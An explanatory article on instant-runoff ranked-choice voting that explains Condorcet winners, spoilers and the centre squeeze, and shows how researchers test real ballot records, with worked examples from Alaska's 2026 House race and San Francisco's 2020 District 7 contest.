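# Condorcet winners and spoilers in real ranked-choice elections: what the ballots show

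## Ranked ballots, instant-runoff counting and Condorcet winners

In ranked-choice voting, voters elect one person from several candidates by ranking them in order of preference instead of marking a single name. If no candidate is the first choice of more than half the voters, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices, move each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. Two U.S. states, the national capital and a growing number of cities use the method. Australia has used it to elect the lower house of its federal parliament for about a century.

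Voting theorists have long known that instant-runoff counting can eliminate a candidate who would beat every rival head to head, and that a losing candidate's presence can change who wins. A few invented ballots are enough to prove that both can happen. Measuring how often they do requires the rankings from real ballots, which many American election offices now publish.

### The ballot and the count

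American election offices mostly call this method ranked-choice voting, but theorists use that phrase for any election with ranked ballots. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) lists instant-runoff voting, the alternative vote and the Hare rule as more specific names for the American count. The difference matters because the same ranked ballots can produce different winners under different counting rules. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) refers only to the counting rule.

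The main alternative to ranked-choice voting in American elections is plurality voting, in which each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. In the 2014 race for governor of Maine, Republican Paul LePage won with under half the vote against a Democrat, Mike Michaud, and an independent, Eliot Cutler. Pereira (2026), in *Ranked choice voting explained as voters in 2 states rank congressional picks*, uses that race to explain the appeal of ranking, which would have let Cutler's supporters name a second choice. The ballots had no room for second choices, so nobody knows what they would have been.

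On a ranked ballot, voters can usually rank just one candidate or continue down the list. Some places limit the number of rankings. Minneapolis, for example, lets voters rank up to three candidates, however many are running.

1. Officials count each ballot for its first choice. A candidate with more than half of these votes wins, and the count is over.
2. If nobody has a majority, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out.
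3. Each of that candidate's ballots moves to the highest-ranked candidate still in the race.
4. Officials check again for a majority, this time of the ballots still counting, and go back to step 2 if there is none.

Alaska's election of November 2026 for its only seat in the U.S. House needed several rounds. The Republican incumbent, Nick Begich, led with 47.5% of first choices and the independent Bill Hill had 41.7%, according to Huang (2026), in *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, published by FairVote, an advocacy group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting. Two other candidates, the Democrat Eric Hafner and the Libertarian Jim McDermott, shared most of the rest. State rules treat unresolved write-in votes as a single group and remove them first, as Hanson (2026), in *The Alaska Race That’s Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest*, explains. The official count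 then ran like this:

| | After write-ins | After McDermott | After Hafner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begich | 136,723 | 138,784 | 140,412 |
| Hill | 120,229 | 122,341 | 133,044 |
| Hafner | 22,893 | 23,835 | out |
| McDermott | 7,650 | out | out |
| Ballots still counting | 287,495 | 284,960 | 273,456 |

McDermott had the fewest votes, 7,650, and was eliminated. Of those ballots, 2,112 moved to Hill, 2,061 to Begich and 942 to Hafner. The other 2,535 had no usable next choice and left the count as what election officials call exhausted ballots. Begich still had less than half the vote, so Hafner was eliminated next. Hill gained 10,703 of Hafner's ballots and Begich only 1,628, but Hill had started too far behind, and Begich won with 51.35% of the ballots still in the count.

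The races for governor and U.S. Senate on the same ballot ended at step 1 of the IRV count because Democrats Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins and Mary Peltola each had a majority of first choices.

### Where public elections use it

San Francisco has used IRV for city offices since 2004. Maine began using it in 2018 for state primaries and federal offices, and New York City in 2021 for city primaries. Alaska's voters approved the method in 2020 and first used it in 2022, after an open primary that sends four candidates to the general election. Voters in Washington, DC, the newest large user, passed an initiative in 2024. *Results from Washington, DC’s ranked choice voting general election* (Reisman 2026) reports the city's first ranked general election, held in November 2026 after a ranked primary in June.

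FairVote, which advocates for ranked-choice voting, keeps running totals of its use. Hutchinson (2026), in *Ranked choice voting delivers better city elections*, counts two states, two counties and twelve cities that held ranked elections on November 3, 2026. Sumpter (2026), in *A big night for ranked choice voting*, reports that 10 American cities used the system in 2016 and expects more than 50 cities, counties and states to use it after the 2026 ballot measures. Not every contest in these places is a single-winner IRV election. Washington's at-large council race, for instance, fills two seats, and officials there stop eliminating candidates when two remain.

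By Pereira's count, 19 states had banned ranked-choice voting by October 2026. In Alaska, a 2024 repeal measure failed by 743 votes after a recount (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Opponents tried again in November 2026 with Ballot Measure 2, which would have brought back party primaries and single-choice general elections. Alaskans rejected it by 54% to 46%, in the complete count that Huang reports.

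Australians call instant-runoff counting "preferential voting". Voters must rank every candidate in elections to Australia's House of Representatives, so a valid ballot cannot run out of ranked candidates during the count, as ballots in Alaska can.

### Head-to-head counts and the Condorcet winner

Only Begich and Hill remained in the last round in Alaska, so each ballot counted for whichever of them the voter had ranked higher. This is a head-to-head count, which compares the number of ballots ranking one candidate above another with the number ranking them the other way. With the full rankings, anyone can make the same comparison for any pair of candidates, including pairs who never faced each other in a final round.

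When a ballot doesn't rank every candidate, Graham-Squire and McCune treat the unranked candidates as tied for last place. A ballot that names only Hill counts for Hill against Begich, but for neither candidate when Begich is compared with Hafner. So a candidate can win a head-to-head count with less than half of all the ballots in the election.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who wins the head-to-head count against every other candidate. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed the test. Some elections have no such candidate, because head-to-head results can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A Condorcet failure occurs when a Condorcet winner exists but loses the election.

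A candidate with a majority of first choices is always the Condorcet winner, since more than half the voters put that candidate above each rival. Without such a majority, the official round totals often don't show which candidate, if any, is the Condorcet winner. After McDermott's elimination, for example, Begich had 138,784 votes, and Hafner and Hill had 146,176 between them. If all of Hill's voters preferred Hafner to Begich, Hafner would have won a head-to-head count against Begich. This is far-fetched, since the state's Democrats had backed Hill rather than Hafner, but the round totals can't rule it out, so checking it requires the rankings on the individual ballots.

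An invented election with 100 voters and three candidates shows how IRV and the head-to-head counts can disagree:

| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

In the instant-runoff count, A has 40 first choices, B has 35 and C has 25. Nobody has a majority of the 100 ballots, so C, who has the fewest first choices, is eliminated. All 25 of C's ballots rank A second, so A wins the final round by 65 to 35.

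On the same ballots, C beats each rival in a head-to-head comparison. The 35 voters in the second row and the 25 in the third prefer C to A, so C wins that comparison 60 to 40. The 40 voters in the first row and the 25 in the third prefer C to B, so C wins that one 65 to 35. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, but IRV eliminates C first, an outcome called a Condorcet failure.

Seventy-five of the 100 voters ranked C second, and the IRV count never used those rankings. A ballot moves to its second choice only when its first choice is eliminated, and A and B both lasted to the final round. A beat B 65 to 35 in that round, but 60 of the 100 voters preferred C to A.

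Whether C should have won is a separate question. Graham-Squire and McCune write that the theoretical literature regards Condorcet winners as "consensus" or "strong" candidates who "should" win. A defender of IRV could answer that only a quarter of voters ranked C first, and that first choices deserve extra weight. Ballot data cannot settle which view is right, but researchers can use it to count how often the choice between them would change who takes office.

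### What counts as a spoiler

In everyday use, a spoiler is a minor candidate who takes votes from a stronger one with similar views. Ralph Nader in the 2000 U.S. presidential election is the usual American example. Researchers who work with ranked ballots need a definition they can check, so they define a spoiler as a losing candidate, or a set of losing candidates, whose removal from all ballots changes the winner. Under this definition, a spoiler does not have to be a minor candidate, and the candidate's motives are irrelevant.

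In the 100-ballot election, the spoiler is B, who came second. Without B, the 35 ballots in the second row would count for C, who would defeat A by 60 to 40. B's supporters fare worst, because they ranked A last and got A, but would have got C, their second choice, if B had not run.

Every Condorcet failure involves a spoiler in this sense. Removing every losing candidate except the Condorcet winner leaves a contest between that candidate and the IRV winner, which the Condorcet winner wins by definition. For this reason, Graham-Squire and McCune treat the Condorcet failure as a special case of the spoiler effect. Spoilers can also occur without a Condorcet failure. Removing a loser can change the result when there is a cycle. With four or more candidates, it can do so even when IRV has elected the Condorcet winner, because it may change the order in which the others are eliminated.

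Alaska's 2026 Senate race illustrates the difference between the everyday meaning of "spoiler" and the definition researchers use. The Republican incumbent, Senator Dan S. Sullivan, faced Peltola and a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan. The New York Times reported that operatives aligned with Peltola had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator, and Percival notes that Peltola denied any part in it. But Peltola finished with 50.14% of first choices, according to Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026). Peltola would still have more than half if the second Sullivan, or every losing candidate except the senator, were removed from the ballots, so the race had no spoiler by the researchers' definition.

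That conclusion applies only to the ballots as voters marked them. Deleting a candidate from the ballots does not show what would have happened if the candidate had not run, because some people might then have voted differently or stayed at home.

### Possible failures and frequent ones

Real ballots are needed to find out how often a Condorcet winner loses an IRV election and how often removing losing candidates would change the result. The 100-ballot example can't show either, because its numbers were chosen to produce a failure.

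Small changes to the ballots undo that failure. Suppose six of B's 35 voters move C to first place. C now has 31 first choices and B has 29, so B drops out, B's ballots go to C, and IRV elects C by 60 to 40. Or suppose eleven of B's voters prefer A to C. Then A beats C head to head by 51 to 49, which makes A the Condorcet winner, and IRV elects A as before. The failure requires a candidate who beats each rival head to head despite having few first choices. Real electorates might rarely produce such a candidate, or might do so regularly under some political conditions, and we cannot tell which from arithmetic alone.

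Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no ranked voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every possible election. General theorems like this one do not show how often a rule violates those conditions in real elections.

Any reported rate also depends on which elections are counted. A candidate with a majority of first choices wins under IRV, is the Condorcet winner, and would still win if any of the losers dropped out, so such a race can have neither a losing Condorcet winner nor a spoiler. Graham-Squire and McCune therefore collected only elections in which no candidate had a first-choice majority. Including majority wins as well would lower the rate, because the same number of failures would be divided by more elections.

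## How the count can eliminate a Condorcet winner

### The last round is a head-to-head count

When two candidates remain in an IRV count, their totals are the head-to-head count between them, since ballots that rank neither are no longer counted. A Condorcet winner wins every head-to-head count, so one who reaches the last round wins the election.

Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, made this argument in 1882 about French elections, in which the top two candidates went on to a second vote. He wrote in *Methods of the Second Class* that a best candidate who could "survive the ordeal of the first election" must win the second. Morton (2025) applies the argument to IRV in *The Australian Vote*, noting that, ties aside, every election has exactly one pair of finalists and the head-to-head count between them decides the result.

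Officials often stop the count while three or more candidates remain, once someone has a majority of the ballots still counting. This does not change the argument, because that candidate would beat each of the others head to head. If the Condorcet winner is still in the count, the candidate with the majority must be the Condorcet winner. So a Condorcet failure can happen only if the count eliminates the Condorcet winner before the last round.

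The same reasoning applies to a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head count. Grofman and Feld (2004) point out in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)* that such a candidate cannot win under IRV, because the winner must have beaten at least one rival.

Ties can create an exception, depending on the exact rule for breaking them (McCune and Wilson, 2026, *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*). Suppose A has 40 first choices, B and C have 30 each, and all of B's and C's voters rank A last. If the rules eliminate B and C together, A wins as the only candidate left, despite losing to each of them head-to-head, 60 to 40. If officials draw lots and eliminate only one, the other beats A.

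The guarantee is weak when there are many candidates. Suppose head-to-head majorities rank a long list of candidates in a clear order from best to worst. IRV can eliminate them from the top down until only the bottom two remain, and then elect the second worst. Nanson discussed IRV under the name of W. R. Ware of Harvard.

### When three candidates remain

When the Condorcet winner is one of three remaining candidates, IRV eliminates them if they have the fewest votes. Otherwise, they reach the last round and win. In an election with exactly three candidates, these votes are first choices, so McCune and Wilson can state that IRV eliminates a Condorcet winner if and only if that candidate has the fewest first choices.

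Morton proves that a Condorcet winner with more than a third of first choices cannot be eliminated, however many candidates run. While three or more candidates remain, the Condorcet winner's rivals share less than two-thirds of the votes, so at least one of them has less than a third and ranks below the Condorcet winner. A candidate's total never falls during the count, so the Condorcet winner stays safe until the final round. The same applies to a Condorcet winner who starts lower and passes one-third through transfers.

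Just below one-third, the protection disappears:

| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | A | B | C |
| 34 | C | B | A |
| 32 | B | C | A |

B beats both A and C head-to-head, 66 to 34. IRV eliminates B, who has the fewest first choices (32), and C wins. If two of A's voters had put B first instead, A would have been eliminated and B would have won the last round 66 to 34. Even a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest by a wide margin can be eliminated for being a couple of first choices behind.

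A Condorcet winner can have far fewer first choices than B has here. The number can be zero with four candidates, but not with three, because at least half the voters would then rank the same rival first, and the Condorcet winner could not beat that rival. In an example Morton discusses, 40% of voters rank the candidates A, C, B, D; 35% rank them B, C, D, A; and 25% rank them D, C, B, A. Nobody ranks C first, yet C beats A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and D by 75 to 25. IRV eliminates C and then D, and B defeats A.

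Morton, who defends IRV, thinks it reasonable to pass over a candidate whom no voter put first. If the same voters were filling three seats by proportional representation, Morton adds, nobody would find it odd to elect A, B and D and leave out C. Robert Richie of the Center for Voting and Democracy, the advocacy group now called FairVote, objected to Grofman and Feld on related grounds, saying that the candidate in the middle may be a "wishy-washy" one with little first-choice support. Nanson, by contrast, argued that a method that rejects a candidate whom majorities prefer to each rival gives a result contrary to the wishes of the majority. The 34–34–32 election is harder for IRV's defenders to justify than Morton's example, because B has nearly as many first choices as anyone.

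### The centre squeeze

A Condorcet winner can have few first choices. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a political line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and each ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. If the candidates are at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the left candidate gets the first choices of all voters below 0.4 and the right candidate gets those of all voters above 0.6. The middle candidate, who is the Condorcet winner, gets only the 20% in between.

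The middle candidate would still beat either rival head-to-head. Against the candidate at 0.3, the middle candidate wins the 60% of voters to the right of 0.4, the midpoint between them. By symmetry, the middle candidate also wins 60% against the candidate at 0.7. IRV nevertheless eliminates the middle candidate, who has 20% of first choices, while each rival has 40%. The last round is then an exact tie, which a small shift in either rival's position would break.

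Voting theorists call this a centre squeeze. The middle candidate has a rival on each side, so only voters between those rivals rank the middle candidate first. On this line, the middle candidate's share is always half the distance between the two rivals, wherever the candidate stands between them. At 0.4 instead of 0.5, the middle candidate would still get 20%.

Moving the rivals apart does help:

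| Rivals' positions | Middle candidate's first choices | Each rival's first choices | Middle candidate against either rival | Outcome for the middle candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 10% | 45% | 55 to 45 | eliminated |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 20% | 40% | 60 to 40 | eliminated |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 30% | 35% | 65 to 35 | eliminated |
| 1/6 and 5/6 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7 to 33.3 | three-way tie |
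| 0.1 and 0.9 | 40% | 30% | 70 to 30 | elected |

The squeeze stops when the rivals are farther out than 1/6 and 5/6, because the middle candidate then has more than a third of first choices. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) proves a general version. With evenly spread voters and at least three candidates, if anyone stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner comes from that zone. In the proof, once only one candidate inside the zone remains, that candidate has more than a third of the vote if there are rivals on both sides, and so survives to win.

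The theorem rules out extreme winners, but the candidate nearest the centre can still lose to even a single rival inside the zone. With candidates at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.9, first choices split 42.5%, 27.5% and 30%. IRV eliminates the middle candidate and elects the one at 0.35, whom the middle candidate would have beaten head to head, 57.5% to 42.5%.

These figures all depend on how voters are distributed. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) notes that when voters are evenly spread, the midpoint beats every other position head to head. If 40% of voters were instead between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest split equally between the two sides, the middle candidate in the 0.3–0.5–0.7 race would have 40% of first choices and win. Concentrating voters towards the ends has the opposite effect. Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate this with candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85. IRV elects the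 candidate at 0.4 when voters are evenly spread or concentrated in the centre, and the candidate at 0.2 when they are polarised.

The squeeze happens because IRV eliminates candidates by first choices, not because it eliminates them one at a time. Grofman and Feld compare IRV with the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places. When political differences fit on a single line, a candidate with rivals on both sides is nobody's last choice, and the Coombs rule always elects the Condorcet winner if voters rank the candidates sincerely. This guarantee fails when political differences need more than one dimension. The Coombs rule also gives voters an obvious way to hurt their favourite's strongest rival, by ranking that rival last.

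### What a contest must look like

A squeeze depends on how voters rank three candidates, so it can happen even if real voters don't fit on a line. Suppose every voter ranks A, B and C, and C, the compromise candidate, has the fewest first choices. To beat A head-to-head, C must be ranked above A on more than half the ballots. Those ballots can come only from voters who rank C first, or B first and C second. To beat B, C similarly needs enough voters who rank A first and C second.

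If C has 30% of first choices and A and B have 35% each, C needs second choices from more than 57% of each rival's voters to beat both head to head. If A and B remain tied, that threshold rises to 75% when C has 20% of first choices and to about 89% when C has 10%. A Condorcet failure is therefore easiest to produce when each candidate has close to a third of first choices and the compromise candidate is slightly behind.

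Ballots that rank only one candidate change the arithmetic a little, because they help their favourite and do nothing in the comparison between the other two. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, give an example with 480 ballots, 50 of which rank a single candidate:

| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
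| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | A | C | B |
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 30 | A | none | none |
| 120 | B | C | A |
| 40 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | none | none |
| 70 | C | B | A |
| 50 | C | A | B |
| 10 | C | none | none |

A has 180 first choices, B has 170 and C has 130. More than 70% of A's voters and more than 70% of B's rank C second, so C beats A by 250 to 220 and B by 260 to 190. IRV eliminates C and transfers 70 of C's ballots to B and 50 to A, so B wins by 240 to 230. IRV never counts the second choices of A's and B's voters. Morton shows that, in general, cutting off every ballot after the first finalist it ranks would leave the IRV result unchanged.

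IRV cannot eliminate a Condorcet winner when one candidate has a majority of first choices. If two candidates each have more first choices than all the other candidates combined, they will be the finalists, because no one else could catch either of them even by collecting all the remaining votes. IRV will then elect the Condorcet winner if it is one of those two. It can eliminate a Condorcet winner only if someone outside the pair would beat both of them head to head.

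A candidate with very few first choices can be the Condorcet winner only if nearly all the other voters rank that candidate second. Suppose 100 voters rank all three candidates, and A has 49 first choices, B has 43 and C has 8. C needs 51 ballots to beat either rival head to head, which is 43 more than its first choices. So all 43 of B's voters and at least 43 of A's 49 must rank C second.

In practice, a Condorcet winner is at risk when a contest has three strong candidates, the compromise candidate is third, and most supporters of the other two prefer the compromise candidate to their main opponent. Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's 2022 special House election both fit this pattern. Nanson reached a similar view in *Methods of the Second Class* about the French method, which produces the same result as IRV when there are three candidates. He judged it safe in a contest between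 two parties that did not run too many candidates, but "altogether unsuitable" with three distinct parties.

### Why plurality voting rejects more Condorcet winners

Under plurality voting, a Condorcet winner must have the most first choices to win. In a three-candidate race under IRV, the candidate only needs to avoid having the fewest. So whenever IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner in such a race, plurality would also fail on the same ballots. Plurality also fails when the Condorcet winner is second in first choices, a case in which IRV elects that candidate.

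Plurality can also elect a Condorcet loser. In the 480-ballot example it elects A, whom both B and C beat head to head. Grofman and Feld suggest that this happened in New York's 1970 U.S. Senate election, when the Conservative candidate, James Buckley, won while two opponents, both more liberal than he was, shared about 60% of the vote. No rankings exist to confirm this, so the claim depends on judgments about how the losing candidates' supporters would have voted.

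On the line, plurality has no zone that keeps out extreme winners. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, with evenly spread voters, any candidate except one at the very end of the line can win under plurality if enough others enter. The new candidates stand close to the candidate's opponents and split the opposing votes, while the candidate's own share stays undivided.

IRV's advantage becomes less certain with more candidates. Grofman and Feld prove that, with up to four candidates on a line, IRV is at least as likely as plurality to elect the Condorcet winner. When four candidates run and nobody has a majority, the Condorcet winner must be one of the two inner candidates, with only one rival on one side. If the Condorcet winner leads on first choices, that rival starts with fewer votes and cannot catch up through transfers while the Condorcet winner remains, because votes transferred from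 the other side reach the Condorcet winner before that rival. The Condorcet winner therefore never has the fewest votes.

A fifth candidate removes this protection. Grofman and Feld spread voters evenly from 0 to 100 and place candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. The candidate at 50 is the Condorcet winner and would also win under plurality, with 21% of first choices. The candidates at 29 and 71 have 20.5% each, and the two at the ends have 19% each. IRV eliminates the two end candidates, and their votes transfer to the candidates at 29 and 71, who rise to 39.5% each. The candidate at 50 still has 21% and is eliminated next.

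Four candidates are enough for the same reversal when voters cannot be placed along a single line. Suppose C leads with 27 first choices, followed by A with 26, B with 25 and D with 22. All of A's and B's voters rank C second. Of D's voters, 10 rank A second, 12 rank B second, and all 22 rank C third. C beats every rival head to head, by at least 63 to 37. IRV eliminates D first, which raises A to 36 and B to 37. C still has 27 and is eliminated next.

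## How real ballots are tested

Testing an election for a Condorcet failure requires more than round-by-round totals, but some databases contain only those totals. *Archive* has more than 7,600 candidate totals from individual rounds of American elections. Stevens's *Recording Ranked-Choice Voting Results* describes a FairVote dataset covering 398 single-seat contests.

### From the raw file to clean rankings

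Researchers need the cast vote record, a file that lists the rankings on each ballot without the voter's name. *Cast vote records* (2024) distinguishes this record from the paper ballot and its scanned image. The record is the machine's interpretation of the scan, so its totals should match the ones officials report.

Ballot files come in many formats. *Ranked-choice Voting for Data Scientists* (Butler, 2021), a practical guide, describes structured data files, spreadsheets with one row per ballot and, in one case, a PDF many pages long. Some voters skip a rank or give the same rank to two candidates. Butler follows the local rules for such mistakes to convert every ballot into a list with one candidate at each rank and no gaps.

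The rules for skipped and double-marked ranks differ from place to place. Under the San Francisco Charter's *Instant Runoff Voting* section, a skipped rank passes the vote to the next choice, but a double-marked rank exhausts the ballot once the count reaches it. Some other places allow one skipped rank but discard everything after two skipped in a row. Suppose a San Francisco voter ranks A first, nobody second, B third, both C and D fourth, and E fifth. The cleaned ballot ranks A, then B. It still counts for A and B against everyone below them, but it loses the voter's preference for C over E.

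No election law governs the head-to-head counts, so a researcher could keep that preference in them. Butler follows the local rule anyway, because the cleaned ballots should reproduce the official count. The choice rarely affects many ballots. In San Francisco's 2020 District 11 contest, Electorama's *2020 11 03 SanFrancisco BOARD OF SUPERVISORS DISTRICT 11* (2020) lists 148 double-marked ballots out of 34,262, or 0.4%. Another 2,788 were blank and don't count in any comparison.

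Write-in candidates usually get too few votes to matter, so researchers often delete them before analyzing the ballots. Graham-Squire and McCune did so for Alaska's special House election of August 2022. Their figures still differ slightly from the state's, with 27,070 ballots of one type compared with the official 27,053. In *Accumulation Charts for Instant-Runoff Voting*, Tenner and Warrington warn of similar differences in their own charts and note that imperfect ballots can reasonably be handled in several ways. Differences this small matter only in a very close contest.

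Next, the researcher runs the IRV count on the cleaned ballots and compares it with the official count. A mismatch can mean that the cleaning went wrong, but it can also occur because some election offices eliminate several trailing candidates together or stop counting as soon as a candidate has a majority. These shortcuts change the published rounds but not the winner.

The researcher also has to compare the ballots with the right official count. RCVis, a website that charts ranked-choice results, has more than one version of San Francisco's 2020 District 7 contest. One copy of RCVis' *SF D7 supervisor 2020* (2021) lists 7,757 first choices for Myrna Melgar, while RCVis' *General for San Francisco Board of Supervisors District 7* (2021), which links to the city's results, lists 7,881. The lower figure may come from a count taken before officials had processed all the mail ballots.

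### A worked example: San Francisco's District 7

Melgar won the ranked-choice count for the District 7 seat on the city's Board of Supervisors in November 2020, in a field of seven candidates. Joel Engardio had the most first choices, 9,272, followed by Vilaska Nguyen with 8,263 and Melgar with 7,881. The city's results summary listed only these first-choice totals. In *Election Results Reporting*, a memo to the city's Elections Commission, Jerdonek (2022) complained that this made Engardio look like the winner with 24%.

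The count eliminated Ken Piper, Ben Matranga, Emily Murase and Stephen Martin-Pinto, in that order. Melgar was still third after Matranga's elimination, 73 votes behind Nguyen, but gained 1,961 of Murase's ballots to Nguyen's 1,070 and moved ahead. Graham-Squire and McCune sort the ballots that remained after Martin-Pinto's elimination by how they rank the last three candidates:

| Number of ballots | Highest of the three | Next | Last |
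| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,237 | Engardio | Melgar | Nguyen |
| 3,316 | Engardio | Nguyen | Melgar |
| 5,566 | Engardio | none | none |
| 4,050 | Melgar | Engardio | Nguyen |
| 5,708 | Melgar | Nguyen | Engardio |
| 1,894 | Melgar | none | none |
| 2,251 | Nguyen | Engardio | Melgar |
| 6,909 | Nguyen | Melgar | Engardio |
| 1,695 | Nguyen | none | none |

These are 36,626 ballots. Another 2,706 had already exhausted, which accounts for all 39,332 ballots in the first round.

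To count a head-to-head contest between two candidates, a program reads down each clean ballot until it finds one of them and adds a vote for that candidate, even if the ballot doesn't rank the other. It skips ballots that rank neither.

Melgar's count against Engardio starts with the 11,652 ballots that have Melgar highest. The 6,909 ballots that rank Nguyen, Melgar and Engardio in that order bring it to 18,561. Engardio has 14,119 ballots, plus 2,251 from Nguyen's voters, for 16,370. The same procedure for the other two pairs fills in this table, where each number is the ballots ranking the candidate in the row above the candidate in the column:

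| | Over Melgar | Over Engardio | Over Nguyen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melgar | – | 18,561 | 16,889 |
| Engardio | 16,370 | – | 18,169 |
| Nguyen | 14,171 | 16,563 | – |

A candidate wins a comparison when the number in their row is larger than the opposing number in the other candidate's row. Melgar beats Engardio by 2,191 votes and Nguyen by 2,718, and Engardio beats Nguyen. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) use a more compact table that records only the winner's margin and gives the loser a zero. In that table, a Condorcet winner has a positive number in every cell of their row except the one that pairs them with themselves.

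The IRV count on the same ballots eliminates Nguyen, who has 10,855 votes. Of those votes, 6,909 move to Melgar and 2,251 to Engardio, and Melgar wins by 18,561 to 16,370. Melgar also wins the head-to-head counts.

To be the Condorcet winner of the full contest, Melgar must also beat the four candidates eliminated earlier. The final-three table can't show this because it omits them. Seven candidates make 21 pairs, and a program needs the complete ballots to compare every pair. Graham-Squire and McCune ran that test and found that District 7 had a Condorcet winner and no Condorcet failure, so Melgar must have beaten those four.

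IRV came closer to eliminating Melgar, the Condorcet winner, than the head-to-head margins suggest. With three candidates left, Melgar was only 797 votes ahead of Nguyen. If 798 of the voters who ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third had swapped their top two, Nguyen would have had 11,653 votes to Melgar's 11,652, and IRV would have eliminated Melgar. Engardio would then have beaten Nguyen by 17,371 to 17,361. Melgar would still have been the Condorcet winner, because these voters would still have ranked Melgar below both rivals, leaving Melgar's head-to-head counts unchanged. Graham-Squire and McCune use a shift of 800 such ballots to make a different point, that Engardio could have won by being ranked lower.

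### Testing for spoilers

Researchers look for spoilers with the removal test, in which they delete losing candidates from every ballot and run the IRV count again. Among the last three candidates in District 7, Melgar still wins if either of the other two is deleted. Deleting Nguyen doesn't change the final round between Melgar and Engardio, and with Engardio deleted, Melgar beats Nguyen by 16,889 to 14,171.

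A full test must try removing every set of losers, because removing two candidates together can change the winner even when removing either one alone does not. This would happen in the earlier 100-ballot election, in which A beat B after IRV eliminated C, if B were replaced by two near-identical candidates, B1 and B2, with 18 and 17 first choices. Each one's supporters would rank the other second, C third and A last. If either were removed, the other would get all 35 votes, IRV would eliminate C first and A would still win. If both were removed, C would beat A 60–40.

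A test that removes one candidate at a time would find no spoiler in that election, even though C, the Condorcet winner, lost. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) uses such a test on 444 elections, so its count of spoilers is not directly comparable with one based on sets of candidates.

Testing every set of losers is difficult because there can be so many. District 7 had six losers, who form 64 possible sets. Two of these need no test, because removing nobody changes nothing and removing all six leaves only the winner. A computer can quickly do the other 62 recounts. But each extra candidate doubles the number of sets. Minneapolis's 2013 mayoral election had 35 candidates, so its 34 losers form about 17 billion sets.

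Graham-Squire and McCune could not run that many recounts. In every election they tested removing each losing candidate alone, and in elections with many candidates they also tested removing every pair. Minneapolis required 34 single removals and 561 pairs. When an election had more than twelve candidates, they also ran the IRV count until ten candidates remained and tested that smaller contest, whose nine losers form only 512 combinations.

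Starting from the last ten candidates in Minneapolis is equivalent to deleting the first 25 along with any others under test, so the method covers some very large sets. It can miss a set of three or more losers whose removal changes the winner only while at least one of those 25 stays in the race. Such a set may be unlikely, but the method can't rule it out, so the number of elections found to have spoilers is a minimum. The Condorcet test doesn't have this gap, because even 35 candidates make only 595 pairs and a program can count them all.

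### Where the ballots come from

Graham-Squire and McCune gathered most of their 182 American elections from the websites of election offices and requested some files that the offices had not posted. About two-thirds of the elections come from four cities, with 41 from New York City (all in 2021), 32 from San Francisco, 26 from Minneapolis and 21 from Oakland. Most of the 182 elections were for local office, so they provide less evidence about statewide or congressional races.

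FairVote, the advocacy group, later put a public collection of cast vote records on the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive for research data. Graham-Squire and McCune added a few contests from it, and Calia and colleagues used 430 sets of single-seat ballots. Anyone can recount the ballots and compare the totals with official results, so FairVote's role as compiler is not a serious problem for the tests. Olson's *RCV Election Data* is a separate collection of 382 files converted from election offices' own records. A greater limitation is that neither collection can include places that don't release their ballots. San Francisco publishes the full rankings before it certifies an election, a practice FairVote praises in *San Francisco elections set gold standard for reporting ranked choice voting results*.

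These ballots are the most direct evidence on IRV in the United States. The voters knew they were filling one seat by IRV, and researchers can check their work against an official IRV count.

PrefLib, an online library of preference data, has ballots from public elections, such as Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, and from other votes. Its *Electoral Reform Society (ERS) Data (00007)* covers 86 elections in trade unions, professional bodies and other non-profit organisations, with between nine and 3,419 voters each. These ballots are useful for studying how people rank candidates and how often counting rules disagree, but they are weak evidence about public elections. With nine voters, a single ballot can easily create or remove a Condorcet failure.

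The Australian state of New South Wales provides ballots from partisan, single-seat parliamentary elections held under IRV. Voters there may rank as many or as few candidates as they like, so the ballots can't show what happens in Australia's federal House elections, where voters must rank every candidate. Australian parties also hand out recommended rankings at polling places, so some ballots reflect a party's advice as well as the voter's own views.

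Scotland has far more contests, but its council elections fill several seats at once, so researchers count the same ballots as if only one seat were available. There is no official single-seat result to check the recount against. A party that hopes to win two seats may also run two or three candidates, who divide its first choices, whereas it would probably nominate only one in a contest for one seat.

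Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data* also tests versions of the Scottish ballots with one candidate per party. One version keeps the party's candidate with the most first choices. Another keeps whichever of the party's candidates each voter ranked highest. The project tries eight ways of reducing each party to one candidate, because no ballot shows whom the party would have nominated or how its supporters would have ranked that person.

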